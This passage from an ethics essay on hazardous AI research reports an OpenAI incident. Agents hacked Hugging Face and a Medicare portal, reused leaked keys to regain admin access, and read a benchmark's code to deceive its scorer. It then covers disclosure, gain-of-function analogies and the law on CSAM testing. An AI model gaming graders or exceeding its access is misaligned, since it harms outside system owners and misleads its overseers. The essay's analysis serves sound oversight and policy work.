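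OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, locked away the research model and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing where models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools. It is also building more isolated test environments, training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and writing clearer rules on who can halt a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

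The 30-minute rule is the most ethically interesting change because it makes stopping the default. On 27 June staff correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them continue. Under the new rule, a correct identification would be a reason to pause. The rule helps only if the system classes the alert as severe, and the June alert could easily have been classed lower.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the May warnings and the decision of 27 June. Public authorities may investigate further. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

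### The duty to tell people, and to put things right

In June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements are sensible, because even if the effects were minor, the government spent three months unable to confirm that or warn anyone the breach might have affected.

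There is some dispute over whether the Medicare incident was a hack. The word usually suggests breaking through a protection, but a system can also expose data because its owner left a way in. The line was blurred in the Hugging Face case, where some of the credentials that agents used were already public and the application on Modal did not require a login. The distinction may matter for legal liability and for deciding who should fix what, but the duty to notify applies either way. If anything, an owner who has left a system open needs the warning more, because somebody with worse intentions could use the same way in.

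Notification can be delayed because a developer doesn't know what its agents have done, or because it knows and doesn't disclose it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on the day it found the connection, so most of the delay came from poor monitoring. The duty to notify should begin when staff have good reason to suspect that an agent has entered someone else's system, because waiting for certainty would reward developers for not looking. The first message can be a short note of what the agent may have reached, when, and whom to call. Early warnings will sometimes be false alarms that take up the recipient's time, but a private message to a security team does little harm compared with a stolen password that still works.

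Developers can also give some notice before a test. SACHRP suggests that review boards consider ways to inform outsiders about possible harm. OpenAI could not have warned everyone on the internet, but Hugging Face was a foreseeable target because it hosts AI test materials and agents had already used its users' credentials. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, they discovered that the network name of one of OpenAI's internal services had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If Hugging Face had known to look for that name, it might have identified the source days earlier.

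Kimmelman argues that research systems should prevent harm to outsiders or else make the parties to the research absorb the cost. OpenAI reported the software flaws to the software's developer, worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave Hugging Face special access to models for cyber defence. The five actions OpenAI listed on 21 July did not include compensation. Access to a model is useful to a security team, but it also promotes the product of the company that caused the damage. It would be fairer for the AI developer to pay for the victim's investigation and clean-up, whether or not it was negligent, because it chose to run the test and gets the results. This rule would also give AI developers a financial reason to contain future tests.

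### Storing what a test leaves behind

Files left over from a test can also reach outsiders, even if nobody publishes them. On 19 July, a different OpenAI research model in a separate test found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. Both tests were uncontrolled, and they happened within a week of each other.

Good storage therefore starts with knowing which copies exist. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved by 23 July, then found and shut down another copy on 29 July. It had missed that copy despite having strong security staff and every reason to be thorough. A small university group that keeps harmful prompts on several laptops is unlikely to do better unless it lists its copies, names a person to control access and sets a date for deletion.

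Third-party storage can also fail. The agents took private test material from Hugging Face and copied some of it into a public dataset there. Marking a harmful dataset "private" on a hosting service reduces the risk that strangers will read it, but its secrecy then depends on the host's security.

### Release, access on request or withholding

Kimmelman's definition leaves out harm from published knowledge, and SACHRP would have boards concentrate on direct and immediate effects. A principled reason for these limits is that someone who uses published instructions to hurt people has chosen to do so, which lawyers may call an intervening cause. But the researcher still bears responsibility when misuse is foreseeable and they could have shared the same finding more safely.

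**Full release** is best for checking and building on research. Anyone can rerun the analysis, find mislabelled examples or train a better filter, including students and small companies that no gatekeeper would have thought of. Ganguli and colleagues released their red-team attacks this way, and Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 faulty models. But nobody can take a release back. Suppose one in 100,000 people who obtain a dangerous file would misuse it. The expected number of misusers would be two with 200,000 downloads, but only 0.005 if access were limited to 500 researchers, even before any vetting. The real proportion is unknown, and it would probably be higher among people who seek out such a file, but the example shows how much audience size matters.

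Releasing a test can also spoil it. Some of OpenAI's agents read ExploitGym's published paper and code, which gave them ways to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. Letting everyone inspect a benchmark makes it easier to trust when it first appears, but it also helps models cheat later.

**Access on request** lets outsiders check the work while keeping the audience small. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI's first statement, in July, had described models breaking into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but the outside researchers established that most of the effort went into deceiving the scorer. Anyone relying on the July statement alone would have drawn the wrong lesson about what to fix.

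This arrangement lets the owner decide who gets access and what they may see, so the owner can favour friendly researchers. Established laboratories will also find it easier to qualify than newcomers. An independent body could instead hold the material, decide on requests and publish its reasons when it refuses. For safeguard classifiers, an even safer option is for the holder to keep the harmful examples and score the classifiers that other teams submit. Outsiders can then confirm a result without reading the dangerous answers, although they can't check whether the labels are right.

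**Withholding** protects outsiders most from misuse but gives them the least chance to find mistakes. Forlini noted that OpenAI's technical report left out the prompt it had given the agents. OpenAI later found in tests that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. If instructions and software can make that much difference, readers need to know what instructions the agents had to judge how much of their behavior came from the model itself.

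Leaving out technical details also makes it harder for others to defend themselves. Hugging Face's own account of the attack included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was nearly all text. Security teams at other companies need such details to search for the same weakness rather than guess at it.

The choice among the three should depend largely on whether anyone can repair the weakness. If a flaw is in software that can be updated, researchers can tell the owner privately, wait for the repair and then publish. The same order works for a jailbreak against a model that a company runs on its own servers, but not for one against a model that people have already downloaded, because the old copies will remain vulnerable. No update can make accurate weapons instructions stop working. For those, researchers can publish the success rate, the kind of questions they asked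 and how they graded the answers, but leave out the answers.

Whether to release an altered model should be decided separately, because anyone with a copy can keep questioning it or train it further. Releasing a small model that flatters its users is easy to justify, but releasing a highly capable model without its refusals is harder to justify. Outsiders can study the capable model through a monitored connection that lets them question it but not copy it. This makes replication harder, since they can't inspect the model's internal workings and have to trust that the owner has connected them to the right model.

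## Gain-of-function research: making a pathogen more dangerous to study it

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is routine, and biologists use it to develop vaccines and to design viruses that attack cancer cells. The disputed kind makes a pathogen deadlier or easier to catch to learn how that might happen in nature. This kind resembles hazardous AI research more closely than a challenge trial does, because most of the risk falls on people outside the laboratory.

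### The ferret experiments

By early 2013 about 600 people were known to have caught H5N1 bird flu, and more than half of them had died. The true death rate was probably lower, since mild cases often go unrecorded. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and virologists disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so. According to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*, two teams tried to find out using ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison both produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets.

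Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended against publishing either paper because someone might use the details to build a weapon. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work, but it lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. Both papers came out that year.

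The two sides still disagree about what the experiments achieved. Troy Sutton, a flu researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that scientists now check new H5N1 strains for changes in the part of the virus that both experiments pointed to, and prioritize strains with those changes for vaccine development. That benefit is real but modest. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubts that wild viruses would evolve the same way as laboratory ones, and argues that the work produced no new countermeasure. The virologist Michael Imperiale suggested stockpiling H5N1 vaccine instead, which would not require making a more contagious virus.

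### Two estimates of the same accident

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk that such research would cause a pandemic. US records for 2004 to 2010 showed four staff infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Assuming a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a wider outbreak, they calculated a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

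Multiplying the two ranges gives an expected toll of 200 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory operates. (The summary that the ethicist Michael Selgelid quotes in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) has 2,000 at the low end, which pairs the smaller death toll with the larger probability.)

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same records and concluded that his own laboratory, with ten staff, would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. He got there by dividing the risk again and again:

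| Fouchier's assumption | Risk divided by |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded US infections involved a virus | 4 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent most infections | 10 |
| Staff are vaccinated against the virus | about 3 |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine cuts their contacts from about 100 people to one or none | 100 |
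| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 |

Together these steps reduce the risk by a factor of about 11 million. Some of the figures rest on published evidence, such as those for vaccines and drugs. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of the individual safety measures, and he assumed the factor of 10.

Multiplying the factors also treats the protections as independent, which they are not. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Together they account for a factor of 500, but if one exposure in ten went unnoticed, they would cut the risk only about tenfold. An estimate as low as Fouchier's is also mostly a sign that the calculation has left something out. He counted only infections of staff, but laboratories have released pathogens in other ways, including leaks of waste water and samples shipped by mistake. If the yearly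 chance of starting an outbreak in one of those ways were just one in a million, it would be about 33,000 times the risk he calculated.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to the first step in the table. When nobody has observed an event, its true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is about 0.15%, not much below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. They added that laboratories in other countries had recorded accidental viral infections, and that many infections go unreported.

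Fouchier had a stronger argument about the death toll. He pointed out that no ferret infected through the air had died, and that viruses adapted to one animal often become milder in others. But the less the altered virus resembles one that could spread among people, the less scientists can learn from it about the next pandemic. Fouchier answered that scientists can learn basic facts about transmission from ferret studies, which they must then check in humans. This is a more modest claim than saying the studies provide early warning of a pandemic.

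The two estimates are also useful for different decisions. Fouchier's estimate is for one unusually careful laboratory, so it is relevant to whether that laboratory should have a licence. A government deciding whether to fund a whole field needs an average that includes careless laboratories. Fourteen laboratories were doing this kind of research by 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*.

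The US government commissioned its own assessment from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives the firm's estimate as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. That is far closer to the critics' figures than to Fouchier's. But the top of the range is fifty times the bottom, and two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for the basic research on laboratory accidents that would narrow it, in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*.

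### Selgelid's eight principles

Selgelid wrote his ethical analysis to inform the government's deliberations. He proposed eight principles:

1. **Research imperative.** The more important the question, the stronger the case for the study. Whether a deadly flu could become contagious is about as important as questions in virology get.
2. **Proportionality.** The expected benefits must be large enough to justify the risks, so both sides of the ferret dispute have to be counted.
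3. **Minimisation of risks.** No safer study should offer the same benefit, and researchers should take reasonable precautions. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, object to the experiments largely on this ground.
4. **Manageability of risks.** A danger that people could control after an accident is easier to accept. An escaped virus is less alarming if a vaccine and effective drugs already exist.
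5. **Justice.** Risks and benefits should be fairly shared. A pandemic would reach poor countries whether or not they ever received the vaccine that the research was meant to improve.
6. **Good governance.** Decisions should reflect the values of the public, including how much risk people are willing to run, and not only those of scientists.
7. **Evidence.** Decisions should rest on good information about risks, benefits and public values, which may mean commissioning it first.
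8. **International outlook.** Since a pandemic would cross borders, other countries should have a part in the decision.

Selgelid treats these principles as matters of degree, so a study becomes more acceptable the better it satisfies them. This suits a field with few clear cases, but it sets no minimum for any principle, so a committee that liked a project could let an important research question make up for a failure to consult anyone abroad. The framework is most useful for what it adds to the Common Rule, because manageability, good governance and the international outlook all concern people outside the study.

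### US oversight from the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

In 2014, after several unrelated laboratory accidents, the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017 and replaced it with a requirement that federal departments review projects likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen before funding them.

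A 2024 policy combined this framework with older rules on research that could be misused, and gave top priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, whatever pathogen they started with. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

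The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded work that could be "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed its 2025 deadline for the new policy. About 40 projects remained on hold, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). It is odd that tuberculosis makes up so much of a list meant to prevent pandemics, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

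The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. News accounts have described it as a flat ban on seven kinds of experiment, but the definition has two parts. To fall under the funding ban, research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
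- disrupting useful immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an epidemic that overwhelms hospitals, serious losses to farming, or an information hazard. Research that might meet the definition may still get federal money, but only after a new independent body has reviewed it to make sure it falls outside the ban.

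The lead researcher must first decide whether a proposal meets either definition and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, the researcher and an institutional committee with at least five expert members analyse the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, they add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The independent body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. If it later emerges that funded work may be of the banned kind, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from more for up to five years.

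The policy applies to institutions that receive federal life sciences funding. These institutions must also report their privately funded work of this kind every year. The policy only encourages everyone else to adopt similar procedures. It exempts purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern.

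The independent body was due by 18 October 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage gives them until mid-January 2027 to put guidance in place. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* keeps flagged projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements.

### Is there an AI equivalent?

Some AI safety research gives a model a dangerous ability that it lacked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes one such case. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, had left out data on viruses that infect humans, to make the model less useful for causing harm. Other researchers trained it further on data of this kind, and it gained a modest version of an ability that the developers had tried to keep out. The study showed that filtering the training data is not enough to keep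 a model safe, but it also left behind a model with a hazardous ability.

The case for calling this AI gain-of-function research is that it has the same structure as the ferret experiments. In both, researchers create a danger in advance so that others can recognise it or build defences, the people who might be harmed have no say, and a copy that escapes can't be recalled. Model organisms also fit the description when the planted fault is serious. A highly capable model trained to deceive its developers would be a new hazard in the same sense as a new virus, and its makers would owe the public answers to the same questions about escape, storage and publication. Good intentions did not settle those questions in biology, and using the same name would remind the makers of that.

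Much of the work that people compare to gain-of-function research, however, creates no new ability. Testers who draw a dangerous answer out of a model already on sale are more like a doctor sampling a wild virus than one altering it. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), an opinion column, compares AI development to gain-of-function research and calls the Hugging Face break-in a "lab leak". The second comparison is better because the break-in was a failure of containment. A laboratory can leak an ordinary virus as well as an altered one, so the case for stronger containment doesn't depend on whether the work counts as gain-of-function research.

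Most planted faults, such as flattery, are also too mild to compare to a dangerous pathogen, and they don't spread from person to person. Taken literally, the label "gain-of-function" would cover nearly all AI development, since training is meant to give a model new abilities. A company that trains its next product to write better code may add more hacking ability than any safety researcher has planted on purpose, so it would be strange to restrict only the researcher.

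Elicitation is the hardest practice to classify, because it reveals a danger but also produces tools that an attacker could use. How much danger a team adds depends on what an attacker could already do. The team has mostly revealed an existing danger if anyone could get the same result in an afternoon with a public model, but if the result took months of expert work, the team has created a new danger and should handle the tools accordingly. The Evo 2 study falls somewhere between, because others could repeat the extra training, but a finished model would save them that work.

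The comparison is therefore sound for a narrow class of work, in which researchers give a capable model a seriously harmful ability or disposition that others could not easily produce. The label "gain-of-function" is less useful. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, calls it "a terrible, terrible term" even in biology, where it covers work on both cancer treatments and pandemic flu.

### Vague definitions and self-review

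US policy used to rely more on lists of named pathogens. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that AI evaluators test for dangerous capabilities instead of relying on such lists, starting with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. A list is easy to follow, but it misses new threats and can make people feel safer than they are. Their advice is good for AI because nobody could list every dangerous output in advance.

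The July 2026 policy also moved from lists to outcomes, and it shows how that can leave rules unclear. It bans projects that carry a "substantial risk" of an outcome it names, and sends work that "could potentially" produce one to review. It explains "potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider "non-trivial", but gives no figure for either threshold and no worked examples, so two careful reviewers could classify the same experiment differently. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the broad definitions would impede work on infectious disease.

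A rule against "making models more dangerous" would have the same problem. It could stop a student from training a small model to flatter people, while a company could argue that its far more powerful hacking tools were exempt because they only revealed what the model could already do. A workable definition would list the abilities that matter, set a baseline for measuring them, such as the best public model, and include examples of what does and doesn't count.

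Fouchier's letter shows the problem with self-review. He disclosed that he worked in the field he was defending and held a related patent, and he stated his assumptions openly, so there is no need to suspect bad faith. Even so, he resolved nearly every doubt in his own laboratory's favor, and his estimate was 11 million times lower than it would have been with his critics' starting rates. His critics had publicly argued for a moratorium, so they were not neutral either, and the decision needed someone with no stake in the answer.

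The new US review body is meant to supply that, but researchers still make the first classification themselves, and the body reviews only the projects that reach it. It may audit up to 25% of the cases in which researchers reported nothing of concern, but the policy doesn't require it to audit any. AI companies that pay for their own research don't have to send even that first classification to a funder.

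Penalties can make up for some of this, but they have to distinguish concealment from honest error. Under the July policy, a researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result can face the same five-year exclusion as one who files a false statement. That encourages scientists to be careful, but it also gives them a reason not to look too closely at what they have made. AI developers would face the same temptation if they could be penalised as heavily for missing a dangerous ability as for hiding one.

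## Material that may be wrong or illegal to produce for any purpose

A tester who gets an image generator to produce a sexual picture of a child may have committed a serious crime, even if the only purpose was to stop the generator from doing it again. Such pictures are usually called child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and in some countries the term covers pictures of children who do not exist. By comparison, a scientist who breaks the new US policy on dangerous pathogens risks losing federal funding.

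Developers have good reason to want to test for child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets such material removed from the internet, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The percentage increase it gives implies a total of 13 the year before. The charity also found a web page linking to models that offenders had adapted to depict 128 named victims.

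### The legal risk to testers in the United States

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe who may hold or generate abuse images under US law. Reporting hotlines may hold these images, which lets them help identify victims and remove copies, but they may not generate any. Police may hold and generate them, but might lack the money or expertise to test AI models. AI developers have the expertise, but they generally may not view abuse images, train on them or generate them. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, compared US law with that of England and Wales and found no exemption for testing in US federal or state law.

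In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects purely synthetic images of child sexual abuse unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene ones. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has studied how these rules affect prosecutors and AI testers, and her paper *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) describes the constitutional limits as a challenge for law enforcement.

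Testers can rely little on the same limits, because nobody knows in advance what a model will produce. A generated face might resemble a real child's, and obscenity depends partly on community standards, which a court applies afterwards. A work with serious scientific value is not obscene, and a tester could argue that this protects the image, but a useful experiment can produce an image that has no such value. Developers also have legal duties to report and retain abuse material, so a company that discovers it has made some may not be free simply to delete it.

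Kale and colleagues report that companies respond by testing harmless stand-ins or by not testing at all. They also checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card, the usual document describing a system and its risks. Only two of those cards, both for OpenAI's Sora, reported any evaluation for child abuse material. Developers may have tested some of the other generators without reporting it publicly.

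A company could face legal trouble both for testing whether its model can produce abuse images and for releasing the model untested. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers and researchers who provide a model can face legal exposure over abuse images that its users generate.

Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes Pfefferkorn's remedy, a federal safe harbour law that would let companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. The proposal became more urgent after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly posted a sexualised image of two young girls in December 2025, an incident covered in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*. In a *New York Times* article the following month, Pfefferkorn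 called for immediate hearings in Congress. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes the argument that current law fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which "frightens companies from taking this kind of action".

This criticism of the law is fair, but it only partly excuses the companies. A developer can lawfully test whether its product will undress a consenting adult in a photograph, and can block requests to edit photographs of children without first producing the edits. The law mainly prevents developers from testing whether the finished system produces the forbidden images when somebody tries hard to get them.

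### The British scheme for authorised testing

British firms faced the risk of prosecution that Ofcom had described in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation pointed out in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offence even by creating an illegal image inadvertently. The UK Government proposed a way to remove that risk for approved organisations on 12 November 2025, in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025).

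Under the scheme, ministers would authorise particular bodies, such as AI developers or the IWF, to test whether a system can produce illegal images or whether someone has adapted it to do so. An authorised tester would have a defence to specified offences, including making abuse images and possessing a model built to generate them. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. The government said it would ask experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

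According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The rules could make it a crime to break the conditions, with a fine as the maximum penalty. A fine is a light penalty for leaking abuse images, so the power to withdraw authorisation would probably matter more to a company.

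The scheme is not yet in operation. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, only gives ministers the power to create the defence, through regulations that Parliament must approve. Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the government's AI Security Institute, wrote in November 2026 that the government had yet to implement the scheme. Until it does, a British developer who tests a model for abuse images has no more protection than before.

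Under a broad research exception, offenders would claim to be researchers. Authorising testers in advance addresses this, because police can check a list of approved bodies much more easily than they can judge a suspect's motives. But Parliament will vote only on the regulations, and ministers will choose the testers and set many of their conditions. A company could also be testing its own product, and would have an interest in a good result. Ministers could reduce both problems by publishing the list of testers and requiring an outside body to check their work.

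### Images of adults

Adults can consent to intimate images of themselves, so a developer can test for non-consensual intimate imagery without wronging anyone. Mai and colleagues define the term as intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult, produced or shared without that person's consent. This definition excludes pictures of adults who do not exist and pictures of volunteers who have agreed to the test and to how the company will store and delete the results.

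The law on sexual deepfakes is less uniform for adults than for children. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute such images of adults without their consent, but not to create or possess them, though some states go further. In England and Wales, creating one without consent is also a crime. Direct testing is therefore possible for adults in ways that it isn't for children. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swapping services in which 70% complied with requests to put a face on a nude body. In the United States, nobody outside the police could lawfully carry out the equivalent audit for children.

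Volunteers are an imperfect substitute for victims because a model may have learned a celebrity's face from thousands of photographs, and a test with unknown faces could miss a risk specific to celebrities. This limitation is becoming less important as more people who are not celebrities are targeted. They made up 55.8% of targets in a study of one online forum, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The British scheme would let ministers authorise tests on adults who have not consented, but it is hard to see why a tester should use that permission when volunteers would answer the same question.

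### Nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because it can be secret from the moment somebody works it out, even if that person is a private citizen using public sources. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together in roughly this way. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so the higher courts never decided whether the rule was constitutional. A tester whose chatbot assembled an accurate weapon design from published physics could face the same legal uncertainty.

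The law on nuclear weapons information mostly controls who may know it. A warhead design does not wrong anyone by existing, and governments pay scientists to produce such designs. Kale and colleagues note that access to government secrets depends on security clearance, whereas no clearance entitles a person to see abuse images. The natural way to test AI systems for nuclear weapons knowledge is therefore to let cleared government staff do it in secure facilities.

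Apart from the legal problem, a private company's own testers can't tell whether a secret detail is correct, and an expert with security clearance who confirms it gives away part of the secret. Experts can avoid this by keeping the graded answers to themselves and telling the company only how serious the problem is, or by supplying invented prompts that contain no secrets.

### A synthetic image that nobody sees

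Suppose that during an automated test, a model produces a sexual image of a child who does not exist, and software scores the image and deletes it before anyone sees it. People who agree that such images are terrible may still disagree about whether this one wrongs anybody.

**Making the image wrongs the child it draws on.** This view explains why deleting the image doesn't excuse making it when the child is real. Someone who secretly films a neighbour undressing and then deletes the film without watching it has still wronged the neighbour. Mai and colleagues likewise regard generating a new image as revictimisation in itself.

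This view gives no reason to object if the child in the overnight image is wholly invented, but that is difficult to establish. Models learn from pictures of real people, and researchers have found actual abuse images in datasets used to train popular generators. Near-exact copies are rare. One study that Mai and colleagues cite recovered 109 from 350,000 of the most duplicated training images. Partial resemblance is harder to rule out. Another study matched synthetic faces to real ones in the training data of all six systems it examined, although human reviewers rejected some of the matches. If nobody looks at the overnight image, only software can check it.

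Testers would therefore run a small risk of wronging a real child. They could reduce that risk by testing only models whose training data they know well. They could not justify running a model that an offender had built around a particular victim, since its purpose is to reproduce that child's likeness.

**Production is wrong only through its effects.** Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that synthetic material may reinforce offenders' sexual scripts and lower their inhibitions by making abuse seem normal. The British government adds that offenders use it to groom and blackmail children, and that its volume could make real victims harder to identify. On this view, these are strong reasons to ban images that circulate, but an image no one ever sees can't cause these harms. The overnight test would therefore be acceptable if deletion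 is reliable, and desirable if it prevents other images.

The same reasoning would permit a test using a photograph of a real child, as long as deletion was certain. A supporter could answer that deletion is never quite certain and that a ban with no exceptions is easier to enforce. Those are good reasons not to let researchers exempt themselves. But most parents would think the child had strong grounds for complaint even if everything went to plan, and these reasons don't explain why.

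**The prohibition is absolute.** Some people would forbid the overnight test even if it wronged no particular child and had no bad effects, because they think nobody should deliberately create such an image. This view fits many people's immediate reaction, but it is harder to reconcile with police work that few of them oppose. Investigators copy and study images of real abuse to find victims, which intrudes on an actual child far more than the overnight test does. An absolutist can reply that the police did not create those images, but that limits the objection to creation, and the absolutist still needs to explain why creating an image that depicts no real child is worse than copying one that does.

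**The prohibition is strong but can be overridden.** The law already allows some exceptions. Hotlines are allowed to hold abuse images, US police are allowed to generate them, and British law gives Ofcom and the intelligence agencies defences. The overnight test is about the easiest case for another exception, but a test using a real child's likeness would need a far greater benefit, such as finding a child in immediate danger.

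This last view is the most convincing, provided the first one sets the threshold for real children. Its weakness is that companies can easily exaggerate the benefit. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, which people can download and modify. Testing a company's own closed service does nothing about those models. It could still prevent another failure like Grok's, and a developer that tests an open model before release can at least decide not to release it. These benefits seem enough to justify fully synthetic tests by a few authorised bodies, but not general permission for anyone who calls their work research.

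### Testing without making the image

Developers can try to keep a model from learning to produce abuse images. They can block websites known to host such images, compare training data with the digital fingerprints of known images, and use classifiers to look for new ones. Fingerprint matching misses images that no hotline has seen, and classifiers make mistakes.

Even perfect removal would not be enough, because a model can combine things it has learned separately. In a harmless demonstration, Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blond people without glasses and of other people with glasses, and the models could then generate blond people wearing glasses. About 0.1% of the results showed the combination when the training data included 750 pictures of people with glasses, and 1.5% did with 1,000. In a related test, the team steered a model towards the combination and succeeded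 more than a quarter of the time with only 250 such pictures. Ordinary sampling can therefore badly underestimate what a determined user could get.

A developer might respond by removing either pictures of children or adult sexual content from the training data. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the first approach using glasses as a stand-in for nudity. Their models could still generate pictures of children wearing glasses after the team removed 94% of the pictures of children. Removing adult content may be more practical for a general-purpose product, since many users want ordinary pictures of families. But anyone who downloads the model can train it on whatever was removed, as researchers did with the genome model Evo 2.

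Testing the parts of a system separately also avoids creating sexual images of children. A developer can check whether a model generates adult nudity and whether it can depict children in ordinary scenes. If it does both, the developer should assume that it might combine them. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't show how often the combination occurs or whether a safeguard prevents it. A developer can also test the filter on users' requests with the image generator disconnected. That shows which requests get through, but not what images the model would have generated from them, and invented requests may differ from those that offenders write.

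Some researchers examine a model's internal workings instead. Mai and colleagues describe a method that feeds random noise through a model and uses the resulting internal activity to judge whether somebody has specialised it for abuse images. A website that hosts models could use this to screen uploads without generating any images or exposing its staff to them. So far the method has worked on small add-on files that change what a model produces. It detects a category of image rather than a particular victim, and researchers don't yet know how well it would withstand deliberate evasion. It also doesn't measure whether a model is capable of producing abuse images, which is what most developers want to know. A general-purpose model can have that capability even if nobody has specialised it for such images.

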